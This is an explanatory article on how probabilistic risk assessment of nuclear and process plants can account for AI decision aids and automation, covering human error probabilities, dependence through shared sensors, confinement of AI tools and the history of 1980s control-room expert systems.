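# Incorporating AI decision support and automation into nuclear and process plant risk models

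## How plant risk models count failures of equipment and people

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), estimates how often a complex plant might suffer a serious accident, and by what routes. Analysts list the possible accidents, then estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would cause. The method was developed for nuclear power, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them alone. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces the general framework to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put it into practice in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants. The study contradicted some settled opinions by finding that a small pipe break could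 contribute more to risk than the large break designers had planned for, and that human error was also important. Chemical and other process plants use related methods, including simpler ones that count independent layers of protection such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve.

The same plants are now candidates for artificial intelligence (AI). The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022), by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho, lists possible uses in operating reactors, including diagnosing faults and accidents, modeling how equipment degrades, and planning maintenance. A tool that does any of these jobs may change the probability that a pump fails or that a crew misreads an alarm, and a PRA uses such probabilities as inputs.

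### From a disturbance to core damage

Analysts describe a risk by stating what could go wrong, how likely that is, and what harm would follow, a three-part definition that Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981. In the notation of the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, risk is a set of triplets, R = {(S, L, X)}, where S is a scenario, L is its likelihood and X is its consequence. An older definition multiplies probability by consequence. Siu and colleagues grant that this product is useful for comparison with a numerical safety goal. But it doesn't show how each accident unfolds, and it can give a frequent mishap and a rare disaster the same score.

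Nuclear PRAs come in three levels, as the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains. A Level 1 PRA estimates how often accidents damage the reactor core. Level 2 estimates how often those accidents release radioactivity from the plant, and Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries and contamination. "Core damage" means fuel damage, with or without melting, that is severe enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped the plant.

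A Level 1 analysis begins with initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation such as a broken coolant pipe or the loss of grid power. Analysts assign each event a frequency, the average number of occurrences per year. If a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, but the losses come irregularly, sometimes in clusters, and a long period without one does not make the next more likely. For an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average gap is longer than recorded history, but the frequency is still useful because analysts can combine it with other numbers.

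The analyst draws an event tree for each initiating event or group of similar ones. *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the standard procedure. The tree branches wherever a safety system or a human action can succeed or fail, usually in the order they would be needed. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe, stable state or core damage.

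Analysts must define success before they can draw the branches of an event tree. For a cooling system, success might mean that two of three pumps run for 24 hours. For an operator action, the IAEA asks for a time window, which opens when the crew first has enough information to act and closes when acting would no longer save the safety function. The crew must both diagnose the problem and act within that window.

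In a fault tree, the analyst puts one system failure from the event tree at the top and works downward through "and" and "or" gates to the individual failures that could cause it. These basic events include a pump that does not start, a valve that is out of service for maintenance, a human error, and a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components at once. Software then finds the minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause core damage.

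The core damage frequency, the main result of a Level 1 PRA, is the sum of the frequencies of all the core damage sequences. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 US reactors and found a range from about 4 to 100 per million reactor-years, with a median near 50. The spread reflects differences in plant design and operation, and in how analysts built the models.

### Where people enter the model

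Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that deals with people. A failure to perform a required action is called a human failure event, and the analyst places it in an event tree or fault tree much like a pump failure. The IAEA sorts these events into three types by when they happen.

- Type A errors happen before any accident. A technician tests a valve, leaves it closed, and nobody notices until the plant needs it. The worst of them disable several redundant trains together, as when one person miscalibrates every sensor of a set in the same way.
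- Type B errors start an accident. A worker who trips the wrong pump has caused an initiating event, and the analyst should at least check that the frequency of that event allows for such mistakes.
- Type C errors occur in the response, when a crew misdiagnoses the disturbance or acts too late. They usually contribute significantly to core damage frequency.

Most models cover omissions, where the crew does not take a needed action. An error of commission, where the crew does something wrong or unnecessary and makes matters worse, can create accident sequences that the original tree lacked. The IAEA wants analysts to consider significant errors of this kind but concedes that modeling them systematically is not yet general practice. This gap matters for AI because a crew that follows bad advice may make such an error.

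Analysts must assign each human failure event a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails in a defined task and context. They rarely have enough records of the exact situation to estimate this by counting failures, so they start from a base value and adjust it for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or training that make error more or less likely. *SPAR-H*, a widely used method, has base values of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out a known action. The analyst multiplies the base value by a number for each of eight factors, including available time, stress and complexity. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe the usual settings for these factors as nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some factors also have a setting for conditions that improve performance. A hypothetical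 multiplier of 3 would raise a diagnosis error probability from 0.01 to 0.03.

A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, breaks the action down further. The analyst writes out the scenario and its timeline, then picks out the critical tasks, those whose failure would make the whole action fail. For each task the analyst asks which of five mental functions it demands: detecting cues, understanding them, deciding, carrying out the decision, and coordinating between teams. Twenty factors describe the conditions. The HEP then has two parts:

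HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the chance that the crew fails in one of those functions even with enough time. Pt is the chance that the action takes longer than the time available. If Pc were 0.01 and Pt were 0.005, the HEP would be about 0.015. A diagnostic aid could plausibly lower Pc by improving the crew's understanding, or lower Pt by saving minutes, but it could also raise either one. None of the twenty factors specifically covers software that gives advice. The closest are the quality of the human-system interface, the availability and reliability of information, and how well personnel can understand the workings of plant systems and instruments.

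### One sequence, worked through

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative and describe no real plant. A disturbance occurs 0.01 times a year. The crew should diagnose it and start a cooling system, and fails to do so with probability 0.01. An automatic backup should then take over, and it fails with probability 0.01. If both fail, the core is damaged. The frequency of the sequence is

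0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or 1 in a million per year.

Now suppose that a confusing display triples the HEP to 0.03. The sequence frequency also triples, to 3 in a million, because the HEP is one of the factors multiplied to get it. The increase of 2 in a million is about 4 percent of the median US core damage frequency that Siu and colleagues found. It exceeds 1 in a million per reactor-year, a threshold the NRC uses in its guidance on plant license changes to judge how small an increase is. This increase comes from revising one HEP in one sequence, but a real model has thousands of sequences, and the same misdiagnosis may appear in many of them.

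The multiplication is only valid if each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the sequence. Written out in full, it is

f = λ × P(D | I) × P(B | I and D),

where λ is the frequency of the initiating event I, D is the failed diagnosis and B is the failed backup. The last term is the chance that the backup fails in those cases where this disturbance has occurred and the crew has already misread it. Its average failure rate over routine monthly tests is a different quantity, and it may be much lower.

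Suppose instead that the crew must start the backup manually, and relies on the same faulty reading to decide whether to start it. If the crew has already missed the diagnosis, it might fail to start the backup half the time.

| Illustrative case | Disturbances per year | Crew misses diagnosis | Backup fails, given the miss | Sequence frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in a million |
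| HEP tripled | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 in a million |
| Backup relies on the same reading | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 in a million |

The dependence increases the sequence's frequency far more than the tripled HEP does, raising this single sequence to the median for an entire US plant. According to the IAEA, past studies have often found dependent failures among the dominant contributors to core damage frequency. Two human errors can be linked because they share a cue, a procedural step or a mistaken picture of the accident. To find such pairs, analysts can set every HEP to about 0.9 and rerun the model, which moves combinations with several human errors to the top of the list. They then judge how strongly the errors in each combination depend on one another. An AI tool that informs both the diagnosis and the decision to start the backup would be a new link between errors in those two tasks.

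### What kind of tool, and what counts as its failure

"AI" covers several kinds of tools that pose different problems for an analyst. An expert system follows rules written by people ("if pressure falls and radiation rises, suspect a tube leak"), so an analyst can check the rules for mistakes and omissions, and the same inputs normally give the same answer. A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to sort sensor readings into a fixed set of categories, such as healthy bearing and worn bearing. It is also usually repeatable once training ends, but it has no written rules to inspect, and the evidence for it is mostly its error rate on test data. A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that earn a high score. Its actions change the plant and therefore its own next inputs, so the analyst has to judge whole runs of behavior.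 The controller may be repeatable or may include deliberate randomness. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Its answer can change with the wording of the question, and often between runs of the same question, and there is no fixed list of wrong answers to count.

A tool with repeatable output is convenient to test but can still be unreliable. A classifier that misreads a certain pattern of readings will misread it every time, and so will a second copy running alongside it. For such a tool, the probability of failure is the probability of meeting a situation that it gets wrong. A language model adds a second source of chance, since it may answer correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next with nothing changed in the plant.

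### The missing number

A PRA needs a failure probability for a defined task in a defined context, and a learned tool rarely comes with one. With ordinary equipment, analysts can estimate a failure rate from operating records. Pumps of one type, for example, are similar enough that analysts can pool records from many plants and update the estimate as experience accumulates. Siu and colleagues note that the usual probability of failure on demand assumes that each demand ends in either success or failure, that the failure process stays the same from one demand to the next, and that one demand does not affect another.

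These methods are harder to apply to a machine-learning tool. Its advice can be partly right, or right but too late. A vendor may retrain it, after which its earlier failure record describes a different tool. Within one accident, an early wrong answer can shape the questions that the crew asks next. Conditions in a real accident may also differ from those in the tool's training and test data, a problem known as distribution shift.

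The reliability of conventional software is already hard to quantify. The IAEA says there is no recognized industrial practice yet for assessing the reliability of software modules, and warns that every available method has limitations in producing a number that an analyst can justify. Its guidance covers digital systems in general and doesn't focus on AI. Regulators in some countries expect a numerical estimate that includes software failures, while those in others accept a qualitative review of the design.

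The number would not have to be precise. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes PRA results as distributions of values, and analysts routinely work with inputs that they know only roughly. But uncertainty can raise the mean. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose core damage frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. They assume a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, which gives a median of 10 in a million and a mean of 27 in a million, because the high values pull the mean up. US guidance compares the mean with its limits, so a tool whose reliability is very uncertain will tend to look worse than an equally good tool with a long record.

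In the invented sequence above, 0.01 is the probability that the crew will miss one particular diagnosis, during one particular disturbance, in the time the plant allows. A developer can usually offer only a diagnostic tool's accuracy on a test set, which may contain very few such disturbances, or none. Even if the tool is right 99 percent of the time, its error rate of 0.01 can't be put directly into the sequence, because the crew may overrule the tool or follow it into a mistake.

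## Deciding where an AI tool enters the risk model

An analyst can't use a failure probability for an AI tool without knowing which event in the model it belongs to, and that depends on what happens to the tool's output. For example, a classifier might detect worn pump bearings. If its warnings go to a maintenance planner, a missed warning makes the pump more likely to be broken when the plant needs it. If they appear on a control room display, a missed warning may lead the crew to rely on a pump that is about to seize, which changes a human error probability. If the classifier can stop the pump without human approval, a false warning can start an accident. The analyst therefore begins by tracing the output from the tool to the plant and noting every person and device that acts on it.

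### Inside and outside the control loop

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), by Andreas Bye, can guide this tracing. Bye, who works on control room safety at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time. The loop includes human operators.

The innermost layer is the process controller, which might hold the water in a tank at a set level by reading a sensor and moving a valve. Developers in the chemical industry have already tried machine learning for this task. Bye recalls a 2024 conference talk about a machine-learning agent that controlled a tank's level where a conventional controller was inadequate, and that worked perfectly after training. When such a controller fails, it disturbs the process, so its failure belongs in the PRA among the causes of initiating events.

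A safety loop around the controller shuts the plant down if something goes wrong. Its designers traditionally rely on diverse equipment, analog backups and formal methods, and the nuclear industry has been skeptical of even ordinary digital electronics in this role. Bye doesn't consider this part of the plant ready for AI. If someone put a learned component there, its failure would be a new basic event in the shutdown system's fault tree.

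The next loop runs through the control room, where a tool might filter a flood of alarms, suggest a diagnosis or carry out steps of a procedure. As long as the tool only advises, it affects the plant through the crew's actions, so its effect is modeled in an HEP. Some designs would bypass the crew and send commands straight to the plant, leaving the operators to interrupt if they see a problem. The PRA then needs one event for automation failure and an HEP for the operators' attempt to take over.

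AI tools for maintenance, design work and the review of past events operate outside the control loop. In the 1990s, Halden researchers began using what people would now call machine learning to validate signals and check instrument calibration. The users of such tools are mostly engineers, who have more time to question an answer than an operator does during an accident. But an offline tool can still affect the risk. If it passes a badly calibrated sensor as healthy, the fault stays hidden until the next accident exposes it, as it would after a technician's type A error. Bye adds that AI used in plant design could hide false assumptions in the same way. Such faults may matter more in small modular reactors. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) concludes that HRA for these plants will have to account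 for latent errors more than it traditionally does.

A tool can also move into the loop without any change to its software. A language model that searches old event reports is offline while engineers use it to plan improvements. Once someone connects it to an advisory display, or to a remote center whose experts can adjust the process, its mistakes can reach the plant within minutes. An analyst can also infer little about a tool's role from its name. *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a trial in which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought participants together to examine an AI application that looks for anomalies in real-time plant data. An analyst would still have to ask whether an engineer reads its alerts the next morning or an operator acts on them at once.

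The tool's place in the risk model also determines how reliable it must be. Bye contrasts AI developers' talk of answers that are 94 percent correct with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. The comparison is fair for a component that acts alone, but not for an advisory tool that the crew may overrule.

Bye does not assign each kind of tool to a PRA element, but most of the assignments follow from the map.

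| Tool and its use | PRA element it changes | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Controller of a process variable | Initiating-event frequency | The water level drifts until the plant trips |
| Part of the automatic shutdown system | New system failure in the fault tree | The system sends no shutdown signal |
| Alarm filter, diagnostic aid or procedure aid | HEP | The filter hides the alarm that the crew needed |
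| Automation that acts without the crew | New system failure, plus an HEP for taking over | The automation stops and the crew notices too late |
| Condition monitor for maintenance staff | Component unavailability | A worn bearing goes unnoticed |
| One model or data feed serving several uses | New common-cause event | One bad input misleads several barriers |

Many tools need more than one row. A condition monitor that raises false alarms, for example, also increases unavailability, because technicians take healthy pumps out of service to inspect them. The common-cause row is easy to overlook when a plant buys several tools separately. *Nuclear AI Wiki* (2026), by Michael Hildebrandt, also of IFE, summarizes a series of reports on AI agents in nuclear operations. One of them, *Report 3*, warns that agents built on the same base model share a source of systematic error. If three such agents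 agree on a diagnosis, the analyst cannot treat their diagnoses as independent.

### Ways for a tool to fail

Having placed the tool, the analyst works out what would follow from each way it could let its users down.

- The tool gives no output. If the screen goes blank, the crew returns to its procedures and loses mainly time. A frozen screen that still shows the last diagnosis is more dangerous, because nobody may realize that the tool has stopped.
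- The output comes late. A correct diagnosis after 25 minutes is a failure if the crew had to act within 20, and the crew may have spent some of those minutes waiting for it.
- The output is wrong. The tool may name the wrong fault or leave out the right one, and it may recommend an action that makes the accident worse.
- The output is correct but a person misreads it. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, trace such mistakes to a gap between what a system can do and what its users expect of it. An operator might take "no anomaly found" to mean that the plant is healthy when the tool was only checking the pumps.
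- The tool disappears after the crew has come to rely on it. The crew must then do a job that it has stopped practicing.

When a crew loses the tool, the human error probability (HEP) from before the plant had it may be too low. Skogstad and colleagues describe how skills can fade and attention can wander as people rely more on an AI system, until operators who are officially in the loop have gradually fallen out of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew's HEP was 0.01 before the tool arrived, is 0.005 with it, and is 0.02 when a crew used to the tool has to manage without it. If an accident begins with a power failure that also shuts down the tool's computer, the HEP for that accident is 0.02, twice what it was before the plant had the tool, even though the tool halves the HEP in accidents where it keeps running.

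The timing of the loss matters too. Bye (2024), in *Human Success*, warns against automation that hands control to a person seconds before impact, as some cars do in situations their autopilot was not designed for. A plant analyst should check whether the conditions that make the tool stop working are also those that leave the crew the least time to respond.

### When the crew and the tool share a sensor

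A crew can catch a tool's bad advice by checking it against the plant's instruments, if the instruments do not share the tool's fault. *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022) describes a scenario that shows how this check can fail. It comes from the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in a simulator. In the scenario, a steam generator tube ruptured, which normally lets radioactive water from the reactor side leak into the clean secondary circuit. Radiation in that circuit is a main clue to the fault, but the experimenters hid it by adding a steam line break and failing the radiation sensors. Analysts who did not follow the procedure step by step got the human error probability wrong, and one team had called the procedures adequate because they were industry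 standard.

No AI tool took part in the experiment, but one that read the same radiation sensors would have received the same reassuring zeros and might have ruled out a ruptured tube. If the crew had checked its advice against the display, they would have found that the two agreed. This could happen without any error in the algorithm. Bye points out that in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation worked as designed on input from a flawed instrument.

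As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the tool gives a wrong diagnosis with probability 0.01 and that the crew, using separate instruments, fails to catch it with probability 0.01. The probability of both failures is 0.0001. If both the tool and the crew also depend on a sensor that fails with probability 0.001 and misleads both whenever it does, the total rises to about 0.0011, and improving the algorithm cannot bring it below 0.001.

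The fault tree correctly handles a sensor shared by the AI tool and the crew if the analyst enters the sensor's failure as a single basic event that affects both, and estimates a separate human error probability (HEP) for the case in which the sensor has failed. If the model has only one event for "tool wrong" and another for "crew wrong", the software multiplies their probabilities as if the events were independent. The analyst therefore has to trace the tool's inputs, power supply and network as well as its output. The analyst also has to look for possible cyberattacks, because an attacker who falsifies an indicator can deceive the tool and the crew at once.

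Changing how the crew works solves only part of this problem. *Nuclear AI Wiki* recommends that operators form their own assessment before they consult the AI, so that its advice does not sway them. But a crew that bases its assessment on a failed sensor will still be wrong, so it also needs at least one relevant instrument that the tool does not use.

### Confinement and safe use

Confinement means limiting a tool's inputs, outputs and authority. Bye considers it the first requirement for a learned controller in a nuclear plant. If a controller reads one water level and moves one valve within fixed limits, its range of inputs is small enough for developers to test it thoroughly, and engineers can work out in advance what its worst possible output would do.

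A language model that gives advice is harder to confine. Its designers can deny it authority, as in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, where AI systems may not actuate safety equipment or feed data into the protection logic. But they have much less control over what it might write, and the operators who read its text have the authority that the tool lacks. Bye asks, without answering, what criteria would establish that a system is confined and whether hidden links might create unforeseen common-cause failures.

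Winther and Fredriksen (2025), who also work at IFE, ask in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* how much anyone needs to prove about the model. To show that an AI is safe, a developer needs evidence about the model itself, at the standard that applies to other safety-critical software. Testing alone can't provide that evidence, as researchers showed for conventional software in the early 1990s. To show that the AI is used safely, the developer needs evidence that the rest of the system will prevent harm when the AI goes wrong. In their example, AI can run a car's adaptive cruise control without being critical to safety if a separate function, built from radar and simple rules, handles collision avoidance.

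A nuclear plant's independent trip system has the same role. If an AI controller behaves strangely, the trip system shuts the reactor down, and the owner has what Winther and Fredriksen call a reliability problem instead of a safety problem. The two are harder to separate in a PRA because an unplanned trip is an initiating event. If an AI controller doubled the number of disturbances, the frequency of every accident sequence that starts from them would also double, even if every safety barrier worked as before. The independent barriers keep the increase small, but the model should still include it.

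Winther and Fredriksen still require the developer to show that neither the AI nor the equipment added around it can interfere with the safety function. Some systems have no separate safety function and rely on their ordinary control logic to stay safe. In these systems, a monitor must hand control back to that logic before the process becomes unsafe, which is only possible if the process changes slowly enough.

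In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose treating every AI component as an untrusted black box with external checks. They acknowledge that this gets harder as AI does more of the system's work, because the checks may then need AI as well.

The argument works best for controllers. Winther and Fredriksen deliberately leave out the interaction between people and AI, which is the main concern for an advisory tool. A trip system can work without receiving the controller's assessment of the plant's state, whereas the crew expected to catch an advisory tool's mistakes has just read its advice. A rule that the operator makes the final decision limits the tool's authority but does not make the operator's judgment independent of the tool, so the analyst has to estimate how much the tool influences that judgment.

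### Whether AI adds new human failures

Digital systems and automation can introduce failure modes that HRA has to cover. On whether AI would add failure modes beyond those of other automation, Bye says "Maybe not". Most modern HRA methods start from what a person must notice, understand and decide. On this view, it makes little difference to the analysis whether written rules or a neural network produced the message on the screen. Experience with digital control rooms gives Bye some support, since Bye and colleagues found that the cognitive failure modes in IDHEAS-ECA apply equally to analog and digital rooms. However, they warn in the same paper that digital systems create opportunities for new type A and type B events.

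Hildebrandt's reports reach a different conclusion. *Nuclear AI Wiki*'s *Human Reliability Analysis* calls for new human failure events, such as following wrong advice or overriding correct advice. Skogstad and colleagues also expect that systems too complex to predict could lead to new types of error.

Much of this disagreement goes away if analysts separate how a person fails from the event they draw in the tree. *Nuclear AI Wiki*'s *Report 5* fits the psychological problems into IDHEAS-ECA's existing functions, treating excessive trust in automation as a failure of decision-making and fatigue from too many alerts as a failure of detection. This is close to Bye's position. But a familiar kind of mistake can produce an error of commission that the tree lacks, as when a crew turns off a working cooling system following a tool's instruction. A higher HEP on the existing branch would not represent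 this error, because it puts the plant in a different state from a failure to start cooling and may leave less time to recover.

A reasonable rule is to adjust the existing human error probability if the tool makes a known error more or less likely, and to add an event if the tool opens a path to a different plant state or a different chance of recovery. Bye's earlier advice also leads to extra events. Bye objected to defining an automation failure as the operator's failure to detect it, which blames the operator for the machine's fault, and suggested separately identifying the automation's failures and the operators' opportunities to recover from them.

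Even if the risk model needs no new events for an AI tool, its existing numbers may need to change. Skogstad and colleagues point out that an analyst could fit the tool into existing performance-shaping factors, since *SPAR-H* already counts the adequacy of software as part of the human-machine interface. But the developers of these methods did not set the multipliers with AI in mind. According to *Nuclear AI Wiki*, the dependence rules in *SPAR-H* also cannot represent a response that depends on both the crew's previous action and the AI's recommendation. This situation arises when a crew misreads the accident and then receives AI advice that agrees with the misreading.

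## How risk analysts treated the expert systems of the 1980s

Nuclear engineers were building AI advisers for control rooms in the 1980s. Most were expert systems, with rules that people wrote by hand. Few risk analysts seem to have taken this early chance to decide whether such a tool changes an existing HEP or needs an event of its own. A literature search found no plant PRA that claimed risk credit for an expert system. The record from those years consists mostly of experiments, design reviews and advice on checking the rules.

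### Operator aids after Three Mile Island

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. The NRC later required every US nuclear plant to install a safety parameter display, a screen that gathers the few readings most important to safety. It was meant to show the crew quickly whether the nuclear reaction was under control, the core was being cooled and the radioactivity was contained.

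Computers had also made control rooms harder to follow. The IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the report of a 1988 meeting in Vienna, describes how displays and alarm windows had multiplied until they overburdened operators with detail. Vendors offered plenty of software to sort and interpret the readings. Rouse, Kisner and colleagues (1984), in *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, reviewed twelve aids for the NRC. Some looked for the cause behind a cluster of alarms. Disturbance analysis systems, such as West Germany's STAR, traced a fault from its cause to its likely consequences, and another aid prompted the crew through the steps of a procedure. Rouse and colleagues complained of "rather sweeping claims" by designers and remarked that a newcomer might count more types of aid than types of decision that needed help.

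Supporters expected expert systems to improve safety directly. In *Expert Systems and Their Use in Nuclear Power Plants*, Uhrig argued that they could reduce operator error in the control room and had many uses outside it, such as maintenance and planning shutdowns. The NRC funded the Reactor Safety Assessment System, an expert system intended to interpret readings from a plant in trouble for the safety team at the agency's operations center.

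### From a sensor reading to a recommendation

Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, compared an operating crew with a doctor, who has little to do while the patient is well but must diagnose and treat quickly in an emergency. REACTOR was an expert system under development at EG&G Idaho, a contractor at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. It combined event-oriented diagnosis, used to recognize a known accident from its pattern of readings, with function-oriented diagnosis, used to find the safety function that is failing, whatever the cause. Nelson stored part of the experts' knowledge in response trees, which set out alternative ways of arranging the plant's equipment to restore a function. A response tree resembles an inverted fault tree in that it shows which combinations of working equipment are enough to restore the function.

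In a simplified example, an aid of this kind would work as follows.

1. The software turns instrument readings into statements, such as "coolant pressure is falling" and "radiation in the secondary circuit is rising".
2. It compares the statements with the "if" part of each rule. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the software adds the rule's conclusion, here a leaking steam generator tube, to its list of facts. The new fact may trigger further rules.
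3. It checks the safety functions and finds that the core needs more cooling water.
4. It searches the response tree for a route that still works. Pump A has no power, so the software chooses pump B and a valve that connects it to the right pipe.
5. It displays the route, and the crew decides whether to follow it.

The Idaho laboratory built a prototype called the Response Tree System. According to *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators*, the system assessed a simulated reactor after an accident and recommended corrective actions on color touch screens.

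Nearly all of these expert systems were advisory tools. The experts at the IAEA meeting ruled out software that would replace people entirely or have authority over them. They treated a small group of rule-based systems that controlled industrial processes directly as a separate case.

### What happened when operators used the aids

In 1983 the Idaho researchers asked 28 reactor operators to line up pumps and valves to get coolant to an overheating simulated reactor. They compared performance with and without an aid called a response tree. *Response tree evaluation* reports that the aid did not improve performance.

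The displays did worse in another Idaho experiment. In *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, Blackman and Gilmore (1984) tested 20 current and former operators of a test reactor on six simulated disturbances, including a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. All five groups ran the plant from a touch-screen control panel, and four of them also had a safety parameter display, each in a different format. Two licensing examiners classified every action. Operators gained 3 points for a desirable step in the standard procedure and lost 3 for an undesirable step outside it.

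| Display | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel only | 93.7 | 69.9 |
| Panel plus bar chart | 70.0 | 46.0 |
| Panel plus meters | 48.5 | 74.8 |
| Panel plus pressure-temperature map | 42.0 | 23.2 |
| Panel plus star-shaped plot | 40.0 | 27.7 |

The panel-only group scored significantly higher than the other four groups combined. But the groups averaged only four people each, and scores varied widely within them. The examiners' overall percentage marks for each performance did not differ significantly between displays. Measurements of the simulated plant showed a significant effect in only two of the six disturbances, and one of those effects favored the pressure-temperature map over the other added displays.

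Blackman and Gilmore warned that the control panel in their experiment was itself a compact safety display, unlike the panels in real control rooms. They thought operators with two screens did worse mainly because they had to divide their attention. If so, the experiment provides evidence about adding another screen, but little evidence on whether a safety parameter display helps a crew that has only a wall of dials.

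Later experiments were more favorable. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor. Operators who used DISKET, a rule-based system from Japan, made better diagnoses and searched more directly and much more narrowly than operators without it. A narrow search saves time if the aid has named the right fault, but if the rules do not cover the fault, a broad search may be more likely to find it. An analyst could therefore use the Halden result to argue for a lower human error probability, but only in accidents that the rules cover.

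Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, only partly answer this worry. Their aided operators did better than a control group at diagnosing multiple failures and faults they had not practiced in training. However, the software's designers may have foreseen the faults that were new to the operators. Sassen and colleagues also held that nobody could predict the effect of such an aid in advance. It might leave operators with too little to do or overload them with one more system to understand and check.

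None of these results is an HEP, and experiments of this size could hardly have produced one. Suppose 28 operators each make one diagnosis, with a 0.01 chance of getting it wrong. The probability that nobody fails is 0.99 to the power of 28, or about 75 percent. With an HEP of 0.005, it is about 87 percent. An analyst could therefore learn almost nothing from a run without failures about which value was right.

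The researchers had a different aim. A 1985 report, also titled *Response tree evaluation*, describes a second experiment with an automated version of the aid and states that the project's purpose was to judge the aid's merit and develop criteria for designing and evaluating such tools. Blackman and Gilmore came closer to risk analysis. They scored operators against event trees whose branches ended in a safe plant or a melted core, and suggested that these trees could link human performance data to risk assessment.

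### Three ways to treat an aid in the model

An analyst could leave an expert system out of the PRA, treat it as a better interface, or add a failure event for it.

Leaving the aid out of the risk model keeps the human error probability (HEP) at its old value. This claims no credit for the aid, but it is cautious only if the aid does no harm. O'Hara and Hall (1992), in *Advanced control rooms and crew performance issues*, found that advanced control room technology could improve overall system performance while harming human performance and creating new opportunities for error. If the aid distracts the crew, the old HEP is too low. Still, leaving the aid out fit the thinking of the time. The experts in Vienna expected expert systems to leave the proven approaches to nuclear safety unchanged, so a plant's safety was not supposed to depend on these systems.

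Analysts who treat the aid as a better interface adjust a performance-shaping factor. The calculation is easy, but it applies the same multiplier whether the aid is right, is wrong or has nothing to offer in a given accident. It also hides the dependence between actions that rely on the same aid. Lowering the human error probabilities of two such actions counts the benefit twice, even though one wrong rule could make both fail.

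Adding a separate failure event to the model avoids that mistake, but the analyst must then estimate how often the aid gives wrong advice and how often the crew follows it. The experiments had measured neither. In 2008, Korean researchers built a model of this kind for an advisory system.

The shortage of data went beyond expert systems. O'Hara and Hall attributed the difficulty of evaluating human performance in advanced control rooms to gaps in knowledge, databases and expertise. An analyst in 1992 thus had reasons both to raise and to lower the HEP, but little basis for deciding by how much.

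Regulators instead relied on human factors review, in which specialists check whether a design suits its users. Such review also lagged behind the technology. O'Hara wrote in a review guideline for advanced interfaces that the NRC's principal guidance was already more than ten years old.

In the review method that Rouse and colleagues proposed, the reviewer lists everything an operator has to know to understand each message on the screen, then checks whether training or other displays supply that knowledge. For one display on the condition of the reactor vessel, an operator had to know that a plot changed once the coolant had cooled by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit in 30 minutes. A reviewer who finds that crews don't know this can ask for more training. But the method doesn't convert the missing knowledge into a probability, and Rouse and colleagues admitted that it relied heavily on the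 reviewer's judgment.

Risk analysts of the period more often supplied information for AI systems, or used them in their own work, than included them in risk models. One of the three working groups in Vienna studied how to put the contents of a plant's PRA into expert systems for operators. The NRC also sponsored AI for the analysis itself, including a program for assessing human performance, described in *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (1987).

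Developers who build an aid from the plant's own PRA can reuse the analysts' work on which combinations of failures matter, but they also copy the PRA's omissions. If the analysts missed an accident sequence, the aid will have no advice for it, and the PRA will have no branch that accounts for the aid's failure.

### What checking the rules could establish

The IAEA report recommends testing a rule base for completeness and consistency. A rule base is consistent if no rules conflict and no chain of reasoning loops back on itself. An analyst could translate the rules into logical functions and examine them as an engineer would an electrical circuit, or draw the rules as a graph and search it for loops and minimal cutsets, which PRA software also looks for in fault trees.

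These checks become unmanageable as the rule base grows. With 50 yes-or-no inputs there are 2 to the power of 50 possible situations, or about a million billion. The working group advised splitting the rules into small sets, testing each set completely, and then testing how the sets work together. Five independent sets of ten inputs would need only 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 cases. This reduction depends on the sets being largely independent, which is least likely in an accident that involves several plant systems at once. The group conceded that the scientific literature contained no definite solution.

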